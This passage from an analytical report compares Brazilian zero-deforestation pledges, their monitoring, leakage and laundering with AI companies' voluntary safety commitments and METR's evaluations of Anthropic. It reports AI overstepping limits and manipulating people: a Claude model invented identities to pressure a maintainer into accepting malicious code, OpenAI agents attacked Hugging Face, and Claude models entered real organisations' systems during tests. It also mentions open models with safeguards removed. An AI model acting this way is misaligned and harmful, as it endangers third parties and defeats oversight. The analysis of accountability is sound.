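Other goods have the same problem to a lesser degree. Traders of soy, palm oil, cocoa and live cattle often buy more than 40% of their supply through middlemen, as zu Ermgassen and colleagues found in *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains*.

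Even checks on direct suppliers can deteriorate. Federal prosecutors in Pará audit purchases under their own agreements with the slaughter companies. In October 2021 they announced that 32% of the cattle JBS bought in the state between January 2018 and June 2019 came from ranches with irregularities. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 4% in 2013, because the prosecutors counted animals rather than ranches and included problems other than recent clearing. Still, anyone relying on the 2013 figure would have been far too optimistic. The audit also didn't cover the ranches that supplied JBS's direct suppliers.

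Many companies further along the supply chain cannot say where their goods come from. The Accountability Framework initiative (AFi, 2026), a coalition that sets standards for forest pledges, examined reports that 1,583 companies filed in 2025 with the environmental disclosure body CDP, so its figures leave out companies that did not report. It found that 41% had assessed and disclosed how much of their supply was deforestation-free, and 17% had done so comprehensively and well. Only 3% of the reports on cattle products were of high quality and showed more than 90% of the volume to be deforestation-free. For soy, the figure was 2%. Satellite monitoring in the Amazon is of little use to a food company that doesn't know which farm grew its soy.

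### Thirty yes-or-no questions for AI companies

Wang and colleagues checked whether AI companies had kept their promises to the White House by turning the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using wording from the original text. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

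The 16 companies averaged 54%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the evidence deadline. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments matched the first group's existing business better.

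Securing model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it. Only Anthropic had disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, which is odd because such rewards work only if people know about them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and only they had documented red-teaming for every type of risk in the commitment. By contrast, all 16 companies had reported what their models can do, which they would do anyway to attract customers.

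Companies scored highest on marking AI-made sound and images, with an average of 92%, but half of them made no models that generate either and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84%.

All of these scores measure disclosure. A zero can mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise and published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish evidence. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their security in detail, since doing so would help a thief. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models themselves. Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time and had less to guard, which may explain its zero.

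Points can also mislead. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They rewarded any constructive step because the commitment on research into societal risks is too vague for a stricter test. So the 54% measures how much the companies had documented, and the share of promises they kept could be higher or lower.

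### What anyone can test, and what stays inside

Documents are the easiest thing to check. Anyone can read a frontier safety framework, see when the company published it and compare it with the previous version.

Outsiders can also test released models. A researcher can open an account, try to get dangerous help from the model and publish the result. This works even for companies that made no pledge, just as satellite images also cover farms outside the moratorium. But it requires some tolerance from the company. Wang and colleagues cite Longpre and colleagues, who argue that companies' policies suppress such research by making researchers fear legal reprisals.

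But a released model, like the last ranch before the slaughterhouse, is only the final stage of a longer process. Testing it reveals little about how long the company tested it, what its staff found, or whether managers overruled them. Outsiders also cannot test a model the company uses only internally, even though it may already be helping to build its successor.

The public depends largely on what companies choose to reveal about these matters. Anthropic now publishes periodic reports assessing its models' risks and its safeguards. The first under its current policy, the February *Risk Report* (2026), covered models that the company ran only internally and had one appendix blacked out. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a model called Model 2 that it had no plans to release.

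According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report also disclosed that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Testers using the public product could have found the filters working and wrongly concluded that they were working everywhere. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the failure, but outsiders cannot tell how many similar failures other companies have not disclosed.

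### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator can narrow this gap if the company gives it access. METR, the organisation that first proposed frontier safety frameworks, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey about the model. METR (2026) judged the report's evidence inadequate but, based on later evidence, agreed that the risk was very low.

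METR gained more access as the year went on. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model, plus benchmark scores and other information from Anthropic. Anthropic could edit the published summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

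In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), reports that under the new terms six researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. It also reports that Anthropic gave up its veto but could still redact information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture.

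On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the results of its longest investigation, which looked at how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

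Readers cannot properly check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment it could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it had described in October. Most of the work took place before the October announcement, which may explain the difference.

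METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them because the material was commercially sensitive.

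### A factor of just under two

A second METR document published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what private access can add. In the public August report, Anthropic had written that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

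METR found that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The published wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to two.

The line matters because Anthropic had put a capability threshold there. Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model development effort meets the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

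Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

The episode is partly encouraging, because an outsider found a misleading statement and could publish the finding. But it took the outsider until November to correct a report from August. METR's position is also still weak. Anthropic could decline its requests for data, whereas Brazil's space agency can photograph a ranch without the rancher's permission. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny also notes METR's concern that criticising redactions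 could affect its access to companies.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models for its analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosing such ties helps, but they will be common in a field with few qualified evaluators.

Google, Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, have given METR access. They took part in a pilot in early 2026 that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

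### What government testers can see

Government testers can learn more than the public, but they also depend on agreements with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for sharing information with the government because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. Wang and colleagues found no such agreements at the other 14 companies by the end of 2024. All 16 belonged to the institute's consortium, but the researchers saw no evidence that companies used it to give the government non-public information.

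The UK's AI Security Institute has similar access, and used it in July 2026 to test Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic reported in October that the model had invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. Members of the public could not have run this test because they cannot switch off the safeguards. However, a test of one model does not show whether the company secures the model's weights properly or what it would do if the model crossed a threshold.

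### Does AI lack a satellite?

The cattle trade suggests that AI pledges are hard to check because outsiders lack access to company records, not because AI has no equivalent of the satellites used to monitor forests. Satellites photographed land cleared for cattle for years, but nobody outside the trade could connect a clearing to a particular animal. AI companies likewise have records of training runs, safety tests and access to model weights, but they control that evidence. Satellite photographs of a data centre can show that it is growing, but not what it is training or whether anyone has tested the result.

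Even with full access, an AI threshold would be harder to check than a cleared field. METR had far more data than the public, but its plausible range for Anthropic's acceleration still ran from 1.3 to 3, which includes the threshold of 2. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable choices of method gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. The difficulty comes partly from what Anthropic promised to measure.

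Other promises are much easier to check:

| Promise | What outsiders can check now | What they would need from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or risk report | Date, wording and later changes | The unredacted version |
| Mark AI-made images and sound | Whether the marks are there and survive editing | Very little |
| Reward people who report flaws | Whether a scheme exists and what it covers | Records of reports and fixes |
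| Test models before release | Published results and the behaviour of the released model | Test records and the time testers had |
| Protect model weights | Almost nothing, unless a theft becomes public | Security audits and access logs |
| Add safeguards above a capability threshold | Whether the released model resists misuse | Results for internal models and safeguards on internal use |
| Hold back a dangerous model | Whether the company has released it | Evidence of its abilities and of who decided what |

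The promises near the top are mostly to publish things. Those at the bottom matter most for safety and would burden a company most, but they are also the hardest to verify. A good compliance record based on public evidence will therefore tend to overstate how well the industry keeps its promises.

Several proposals would move evidence from the right-hand column to the middle one. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done on each part of it. They also want companies to say what they would have done anyway, which would help outsiders judge additionality. These reports would be cheap and would at least distinguish companies that have acted without saying so from those that have done nothing, though a company could still exaggerate.

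Evaluators inside the company could catch exaggeration. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to use independent auditors or evaluators. Having several evaluators would make it harder to dismiss or pressure any one of them. But the current arrangement is weaker than bank supervision, because Anthropic can decide which of METR's requests to answer, and a bank has no such choice with its examiners.

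Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR assessment. Legislators could then read the evidence without competitors seeing it, which would address the company's stated reason for the redactions.

More access would help most with promises that have a clear test, such as whether a security control is in place or whether testers had as much time as the company claims. For capability thresholds, companies and evaluators would also need to agree in advance on what to measure and how, as the soy traders and campaigners did when they settled on a cutoff date and a limit of 25 hectares.

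## Where does the harm go when only some companies hold back?

A pledge covers only the companies that sign it, so if one trader refuses a farmer's soy, the farmer can find another buyer or raise cattle on the plot instead. Leakage is harm that moves to places, products or companies outside a pledge because of the pledge. If Chinese demand would have drawn soy farmers into the Cerrado with or without the Amazon Soy Moratorium, the clearing there is still a loss, but it isn't leakage.

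An AI company faces a similar problem when it refuses a dangerous request and the user turns to a rival's model. Researchers have estimated leakage from forest pledges in some detail, but for AI they have mostly shown that leakage could happen.

### Four ways around a forest pledge

Clearing can move to another region, such as from the Amazon to the Cerrado, where the moratorium does not apply. Moffette and Gibbs, in *Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage in the Brazilian Legal Amazon*, used distance from the regulated area to look for farming that the pledges had displaced. They found that the moratorium pushed soy into the less regulated Cerrado, but mainly onto existing pasture. The cattle agreements, which came three years later, had the worse side effect of increasing deforestation. Even so, *Overcoming barriers to sustainable agricultural intensification* attributes most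 of soy's growth in the Cerrado to Chinese demand and only some of it to the Amazon pledges.

Clearing can also shift from one product to another. The moratorium bans soy on newly cleared land but does not ban the clearing. A landowner with an old pasture and a patch of forest can plant soy on the pasture, clear the forest for cattle and comply with the rule on both plots. A soy farmer can also buy out a neighbouring rancher, who then clears new land elsewhere. Crops replaced 35 million hectares of Brazilian pasture between 2000 and 2023, according to the same review. Much of this change was good because farmers grew more on land they had already cleared, but some of the cattle had to move to other land.

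A third way around a pledge is to sell to a buyer that hasn't made one. *Industrial Activity, State Capacity, and Deforestation* (Da Mata, Dotta and Severnini, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors found irregularities in about 4% of cattle purchases by audited Amazon slaughterhouses that had signed their agreements, and in about 52% of purchases by those that had not. This shows that ranchers with bad records still have buyers, but it doesn't prove that they switched buyers, because the slaughterhouses that didn't sign may always have bought from worse ranches. In soy, *Complex relationships between soybean trade destination and tropical deforestation* found that clearing stayed high in municipalities that grew less soy and did not sell it abroad. European shoppers started the pressure on traders, but SEI's *Brazilian soy exports and deforestation* ranks the European Union only third among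 the markets most exposed to soy deforestation, behind China and Brazil.

Finally, a rancher can launder cattle by passing them through a clean farm. The best evidence comes from a study of forced labour, *Laundering and evasion in response to antislavery policies in Brazil's cattle sector* (Mittelberg, Skidmore and colleagues, 2026). Brazil's labour ministry publishes a "Dirty List" of employers caught using forced labour, and the cattle agreements forbid slaughterhouses to buy from these employers or from ranches with recent clearing. The researchers followed 332 listed ranchers through official records of cattle movements between 2009 and 2023.

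While a rancher was on the list, the rancher's direct sales to slaughterhouses in the Greenpeace agreement fell by 65%, or 176 animals a year, but sales of slaughter-age cattle to other ranchers who then supplied those slaughterhouses rose by 60%, or 136 animals a year. Sales of younger animals did not rise, so these ranchers had not simply switched to rearing calves. After ranchers came off the list, their indirect sales fell back to the old level.

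Laundering is also cheap. The owner can file one more transport form in a willing neighbour's name, for about 0.1% of what the animal would sell for, and the cattle may never need to leave the ranch. The records do not follow individual animals, so Mittelberg and colleagues cannot prove that the same cattle arrived at the slaughterhouse. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 128%. They did not study deforestation, but the slaughterhouses checked only direct suppliers for both offences, so a rancher blocked for clearing forest could use the same trick.

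Much of the clearing in this supply chain can happen without anyone evading monitoring. In *Brazil's cattle supply chain is contaminated with deforestation*, Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues report that 81% of the deforestation in signatories' supply chains in Mato Grosso and Pará between 2013 and 2018 happened on properties the signatories did not monitor. Slaughterhouses under the prosecutors' agreements will have to monitor indirect suppliers from July 2027.

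### Cattle: gains on some ranches, losses on others

The most discouraging estimate of leakage comes from *Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage* (Alix-Garcia and Gibbs, 2017). The agreements reached different parts of Mato Grosso and Pará at different times, partly because signatories kept buying slaughterhouses from other companies. Alix-Garcia and Gibbs used those differences in timing, between 2007 and 2015, to separate the effect of the agreements from other influences on the forest.

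The agreements prevented about 6% of deforestation on ranches that had joined the public land registry early, but forest loss rose enough on ranches that registered later to cancel the gain. By the end of 2014, the agreements had made no difference, on average, to forest cover around the signatories' slaughterhouses.

Owners of registered ranches had more reason to avoid clearing forest, because buyers could link clearings to them. The result also casts doubt on whether the improvement among JBS's direct suppliers in Pará helped the surrounding forest.

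Later studies are more favourable. Levy and colleagues estimated that cattle pledges reduced cattle-driven clearing in the Brazilian Amazon by 15%, or 7,000 km², between 2010 and 2018, according to Global Trade Review's *Greater action on deforestation pledges needed to halt Amazon loss, study finds*. If every cattle company there had carried out such a policy, the pledges would have saved 24,000 km². Coverage, the share of a market controlled by companies that have pledged and act on it, was lowest in Pará, the state with the most deforestation. Companies in the Greenpeace agreement had only 26% of the market there, according to a passage of the study quoted by Re Soil Foundation (2023).

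Da Mata and colleagues studied about 170 slaughterhouse openings across Brazil since the mid-1990s. A new plant normally led nearby ranchers to clear forest for pasture. Where an existing slaughterhouse in the area had signed an agreement with prosecutors, a new plant raised output per hectare and caused no further forest loss.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Alix-Garcia and Gibbs measured forest only up to 2014, when the agreements were still new. Da Mata and colleagues measured only the extra clearing that a new plant causes, under agreements that are legally enforceable and audited. Their result is a good argument for enforcement, but it is little evidence of what a purely voluntary pledge would have done.

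### Soy: a little under half of the gain survives

Satellite images can't show which clearings in the Cerrado happened because of a rule in the Amazon, so Villoria and colleagues simulated the effect. In their model of the world economy, farmers choose between forest, pasture and crops, and land prices and trade connect regions. They ran it for 2011 to 2016, first without any restrictions and then with a ban on turning forest into farmland in municipalities where moratorium traders bought at least 75% of the exported soy. The ban makes farmland scarcer and raises its rent, which gives landowners elsewhere a reason to clear more.

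They define the leakage rate as the extra clearing outside the restricted area divided by the clearing avoided inside it. For the moratorium, Villoria and colleagues got these results:

| Effect on forest, 2011–2016 | km² |
|---|---|
| Clearing avoided where the ban applied | 4,090 |
| Extra clearing elsewhere in the Amazon | −1,040 |
| Extra clearing in the Cerrado | −670 |
| Extra clearing in the rest of Brazil | −440 |
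| Extra clearing in other countries | −130 |
| Net forest saved worldwide | about 1,800 |

Leakage within Brazil cancels 53% of the gain, slightly more than the 43–50% in the paper's summary, and leakage abroad cancels about 3%, leaving roughly 44%. More of the displaced clearing stayed in the Amazon than moved to the Cerrado, because many Amazon municipalities had too few committed buyers for the ban to apply.

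Very little clearing moved abroad, because Brazil and the United States compete to supply China with soy. When Brazil grew less in the model, American farmers grew more on land they already farmed. Palm oil production can't move abroad with so little clearing, because oil palms grow mostly in climates that also support tropical rainforest. Studies of that crop find much higher leakage across borders. *Projecting global oil palm expansion under zero-deforestation commitments* also reports that the benefits of palm oil pledges would shrink considerably if large consumers such as China and India did not join.

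The model assumes that everyone obeys the ban where it applies. Its results depend on guesses about how productive newly cleared land is and how farmers respond to prices, although the conclusions held when the researchers varied these. The starting figure of 4,090 km² is cautious, close to the bottom of the range that Heilmayr and colleagues found from satellite data.

Leakage fell as more companies took part. With the moratorium alone, the ban covered 10% of Brazil's forests and domestic leakage was 53%. When the researchers added the traders' pledges for the rest of Brazil, coverage rose to 13% and leakage fell to 47%. When they included every company that exports to Europe, coverage rose to 15% and leakage fell to 43%.

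### Coverage, implementation and leakage in one sum

A simple formula puts these factors together:

**net reduction = baseline clearing × coverage × implementation × (1 − leakage)**

Baseline clearing is what would happen without the pledge, and implementation is how thoroughly the participating companies apply it to their purchases. Suppose farmers would otherwise clear 1,000 km², participating companies have 60% of the market, they apply the pledge to 70% of what they buy, and 40% of the reduction is lost to leakage. The pledge then prevents 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 252 km² of clearing, about a quarter of the baseline, even though most of the industry takes part. These numbers are illustrative, but none is unusually bad.

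Laundering falls under implementation in this formula, because the clearing stays where it was and only the paperwork changes. Poor implementation alone can ruin a pledge. The traders that made pledges in the Cerrado did not fully apply them. Mongabay reported that if these traders had performed as well in the Cerrado as they did in the Amazon, they could have cut direct clearing for soy in the Cerrado by 46%, and all clearing there by about 5%, between 2006 and 2015.

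The formula treats the factors as independent, but in the soy model, leakage fell as coverage rose, so recruiting another company both raises coverage and reduces leakage. If coverage in the example rose to 90% and leakage fell to 20% as a result, the reduction would double to 504 km². Lower coverage likewise means more leakage, because a farmer needs only one willing buyer. A pledge with 60% of the market may therefore achieve much less than 60% of what a complete one would.

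### Where could AI risks move?

The simplest way for harm to move is for users to switch models. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison et al., 2026) examined discussions from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. Some members wanted to get around what they saw as censorship in commercial models. Others cared about privacy, reliability or the freedom to experiment, while weaker performance and the effort of learning the tools put people off. Some users therefore have a motive to switch, but the study did not count how many people had left a commercial model because of its safeguards, and someone who dislikes a filter is not necessarily planning anything dangerous.

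Far more people probably switch to open models because of price than because of safety pledges. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes open models that can do many of the same coding tasks as the leading closed ones at a fraction of the cost. A business that switches to save money would have switched even without a safety pledge, so this is not leakage. The switch still reduces coverage, because the business is no longer using a model whose developer can enforce its safeguards.

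Those open models are the second route. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run it, and the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. Users can also train the safeguards out. On one sharing site, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models with their safeguards removed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that open-weight models spread across borders and are hard for any single developer to control.

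Open-weight models limit how long one company's restraint can make a difference. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the gap on cybersecurity at six to seven months. If a similar gap applies to the most dangerous abilities, safeguards on closed models can give the world some months to prepare but cannot keep those abilities out of circulation permanently.

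But some open-weight developers have signed the pledges. The leader in Barry's cybersecurity comparison is GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu. OpenAI has published weights too. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how, before releasing its open model in 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst case. Forest pledges at least define the land they cover, whereas the AI commitments let signatories release model weights, which they can never recall, as long as they first judge the risk acceptable.

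Rules for only one part of the chain can make matters worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that creates a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard for the second company alone can backfire, whereas suitable standards for both improve safety and performance. The result is theoretical and concerns regulation rather than pledges, but it has a parallel in slaughterhouses that checked only the last ranch.

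The third route is through developers that have made no pledge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that those "prepared to throw safety out the window" may build superintelligence first, but this is not a measured result. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural evidence from a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

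The experiment doesn't quite support the usual fear that a leader's restraint makes its rivals reckless. If a leader slows down, its rivals are less far behind and so have less reason to gamble. The greater danger may be that the leader's own resolve weakens once rivals overtake it. Some companies have provided for this with competitor clauses, which let them lower their safeguards if rivals do not have comparable ones. The experiment was also a game between volunteers, which is very different from a decision by a company's board.

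Risky work can also move inside the company. If a promise takes effect only when a model is released, the company can keep the model and use it for its own research. Similarly, clearing in Pará increased on unregistered ranches, out of buyers' sight. Anthropic's disclosures about its unreleased model and its contractors' chats show that risks can exist away from the public product. They do not show that a pledge moved the risks there, which is so far only an argument.

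### One developer is enough

The forest formula carries over reasonably well to everyday harms such as fraud. If safeguards at the biggest companies stop half of all AI-assisted scams and a third of the blocked scammers switch to another model, there are still fewer scams. Catastrophes are different because even one may be too many. A forest that loses a tenth of its trees is still mostly intact, but safeguards that stop most attempts to engineer a pandemic could still let one succeed.

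Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and a catastrophe at one doesn't change the chance of one at another. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.98^5, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe. If two of the developers each reduce their own risk to 0.5%, that chance falls to 6.8%.

| Illustrative case | Two cautious developers | Other three | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
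|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds back | 2% each | 2% each | 9.6% |
| Two hold back | 0.5% each | 2% each | 6.8% |
| Two hold back, the rest take more risk | 0.5% each | 3% each | 9.6% |
| Two hold back, the rest partly copy them | 0.5% each | 1% each | 3.9% |

These percentages are invented to illustrate the calculation. The two cautious developers cut their own risk by three-quarters, but the total risk falls by less than a third. Even if they eliminated their own risk, the other three would leave a 5.9% chance of disaster. In the third row, leakage raises the risk at each of the other three developers by one percentage point, which cancels the entire reduction.

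The sum also shows why market share is a poor measure of how much of this kind of risk a pledge covers. A soy trader with 1% of the market can be responsible for only a small part of the clearing, but a developer with 1% of the users adds as much to the sum as one with half of them, if its model is equally dangerous. A pledge signed by companies with 90% of the users could therefore leave most of the catastrophic risk in place.

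Independence is a strong assumption, since developers copy one another's methods and may share the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a single shared flaw would strike all five developers or none, and the total chance at the start would be only 2%. It would still be 2% if two developers fixed the flaw and the other three did not.

### Safeguards can spread too

The last case in the table is the best argument against pessimism about partial pledges. A company that develops a good safeguard makes it easier for every other company to have one. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that closed developers frequently adopt safety practices that began with open models, and that improvements in closed systems often inform open research. Frontier safety frameworks also spread from company to company, though imitation doesn't fully explain this, because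 the Seoul commitments had asked for them.

Brazil's ranchers had another reason to join in, because they seem to have received higher prices in areas under the prosecutors' agreements. Da Mata and colleagues compare the agreements to a green certificate. AI safeguards could spread the same way if large customers insisted on them.

Safeguards that require little sacrifice should spread most easily. A rival can readily copy a published filter or testing method, but matching a six-month delay means releasing its own model six months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, while evidence that these work in the long run is limited. It also warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to those that put speed first.

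Still, even partial copying would reduce the risk substantially. In the illustrative calculation, the two leaders' own efforts lower the total risk by 2.8 percentage points. If the other three companies then copy enough to halve their risk, the total falls by another 2.9 points.

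## Who punishes a broken pledge?

The forest and AI pledges set no penalties, so a company that breaks one loses only what other people decide to take away, such as orders, investment or staff. That threat works only if somebody detects the breach, which is often hard, and if people who care about it can withdraw something the company needs. The company must also believe that the pressure will end if it complies, because otherwise it gains little by complying.

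An invented example shows how easily the threat of lost orders can fail to deter a company. Suppose breaking a pledge would save the company $30 million. There is a 50% chance that outsiders notice and, if they do, a 40% chance that buyers react, which would cost the company $200 million in orders. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × $200 million = $40 million, so keeping the pledge is more profitable. If the chance that buyers react is only 20%, the expected loss falls to $20 million and breaking the pledge is more profitable. Breaking it is also more profitable if the chance stays at 40% but the company expects to lose $15 million in orders even when it complies, because campaigners won't believe that it has complied. Keeping the pledge then avoids only $25 million in losses.

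### From chicken feed to the soy traders

Greenpeace's 2006 soy campaign met all of these conditions. *Unlikely green allies* (Mail & Guardian, 2006), Greenpeace's own account, describes a three-year investigation that used satellite images, unreleased government documents and undercover monitoring to follow soy from Amazon fields to European chicken. Greenpeace chose McDonald's as its first target because of the company's large market share. The supply chain was also short. According to Greenpeace, the Cargill-owned poultry company Sun Valley produced half of the chicken products McDonald's used in Europe.

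Greenpeace published its report on 6 April 2006, and campaigners in chicken costumes walked into McDonald's restaurants in seven British cities the same day. Activists also blocked a shipment from entering a European port, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Cargill replied in May that soy occupied little of the Amazon, and that Greenpeace's own campaign against genetically modified soy had increased soy growing in Brazil.

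Its customers sided with the campaign. McDonald's quickly agreed to remove Amazon soy from its chicken feed and joined other retailers in pressing the traders. Asda, Waitrose, Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's all declared their support publicly. The traders announced the moratorium on 24 July, 109 days after the report came out.

Few shoppers could have boycotted Cargill, but they could easily avoid McDonald's, and Cargill could not easily replace McDonald's and the British supermarkets as customers. The demand was also narrow enough that the traders knew what would satisfy it. According to Rajão and colleagues, the campaign only came close to triggering a widespread boycott, so the buyers never had to carry out their threat. Much of this history comes from Greenpeace, which has reason to credit itself, but Rausch also describes consumer-facing companies demanding action from the traders.

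The campaign punished the traders for what they were buying, which led them to make the pledge. Punishing them for breaking it would require rebuilding that pressure, perhaps many years later. Within days of the announcement, Greenpeace was already worried that companies would go back to their old ways "in the belief the heat is off".

### Buyers who objected in writing

When the traders left the moratorium in 2026, the campaign group Mighty Earth wanted their customers to stop buying from them. Its chief executive, Glenn Hurowitz, complained in *Food Companies Must Save the Amazon Soy Moratorium* that too many food companies had issued statements of support without imposing "sufficient commercial consequences". Sainsbury's, the French retailer E.Leclerc and several other European companies had pledged support for the moratorium and its 2008 cut-off date. Hurowitz complained as the traders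 were leaving, so his remarks don't show what every buyer did afterwards.

European buyers also have limited power over this trade. According to Rajão and colleagues, China takes 30% of the soy grown in the Amazon and the European Union 19%. They also report that only 49% of companies in the soy supply chain have a deforestation commitment for soy.

Investors did not keep the meatpacker JBS off the New York Stock Exchange either, despite its long record of buying from ranches with irregularities. It began trading there in 2025 over "fierce opposition from environmental groups", as Insurance Journal's *Meatpacker JBS to Pay $1.1 Million to Settle New York Climate Suit* (2025) reports. Denying credit has worked as a sanction mainly against farmers, as with Brazil's restrictions on farm loans.

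Exposure does sometimes change what companies do. Brayden King of Northwestern University has found that the most successful boycotts attract the most media coverage, usually of one well-known company. According to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, these boycotts cause larger falls in share prices and are more likely to change a company's behaviour. But the change may have little to do with the complaint. Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving* describes a study of 221 American companies boycotted between 1990 and 2005. Highly reputable ones responded by raising their charitable giving by up to 30%, which can repair a company's image even if it keeps the same suppliers.

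The result was better in the cattle trade. Recent clearing among JBS's direct suppliers in Pará fell sharply after the buyers' threats of 2009, though the prosecutors' lawsuits also contributed.

### Are companies that say more criticised more?

In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell (2015) found that companies that try to build a socially responsible image are more likely to be boycotted. They argue that a good reputation raises expectations, which makes a lapse more noticeable, and that activists target reputable companies to get publicity. If so, a company with poor conduct and no pledge may be less likely to face a boycott than one with better conduct and a long sustainability report.

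AI companies have reason to fear the same thing. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the two Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic could probably have avoided much of the bad publicity by not disclosing what it found.

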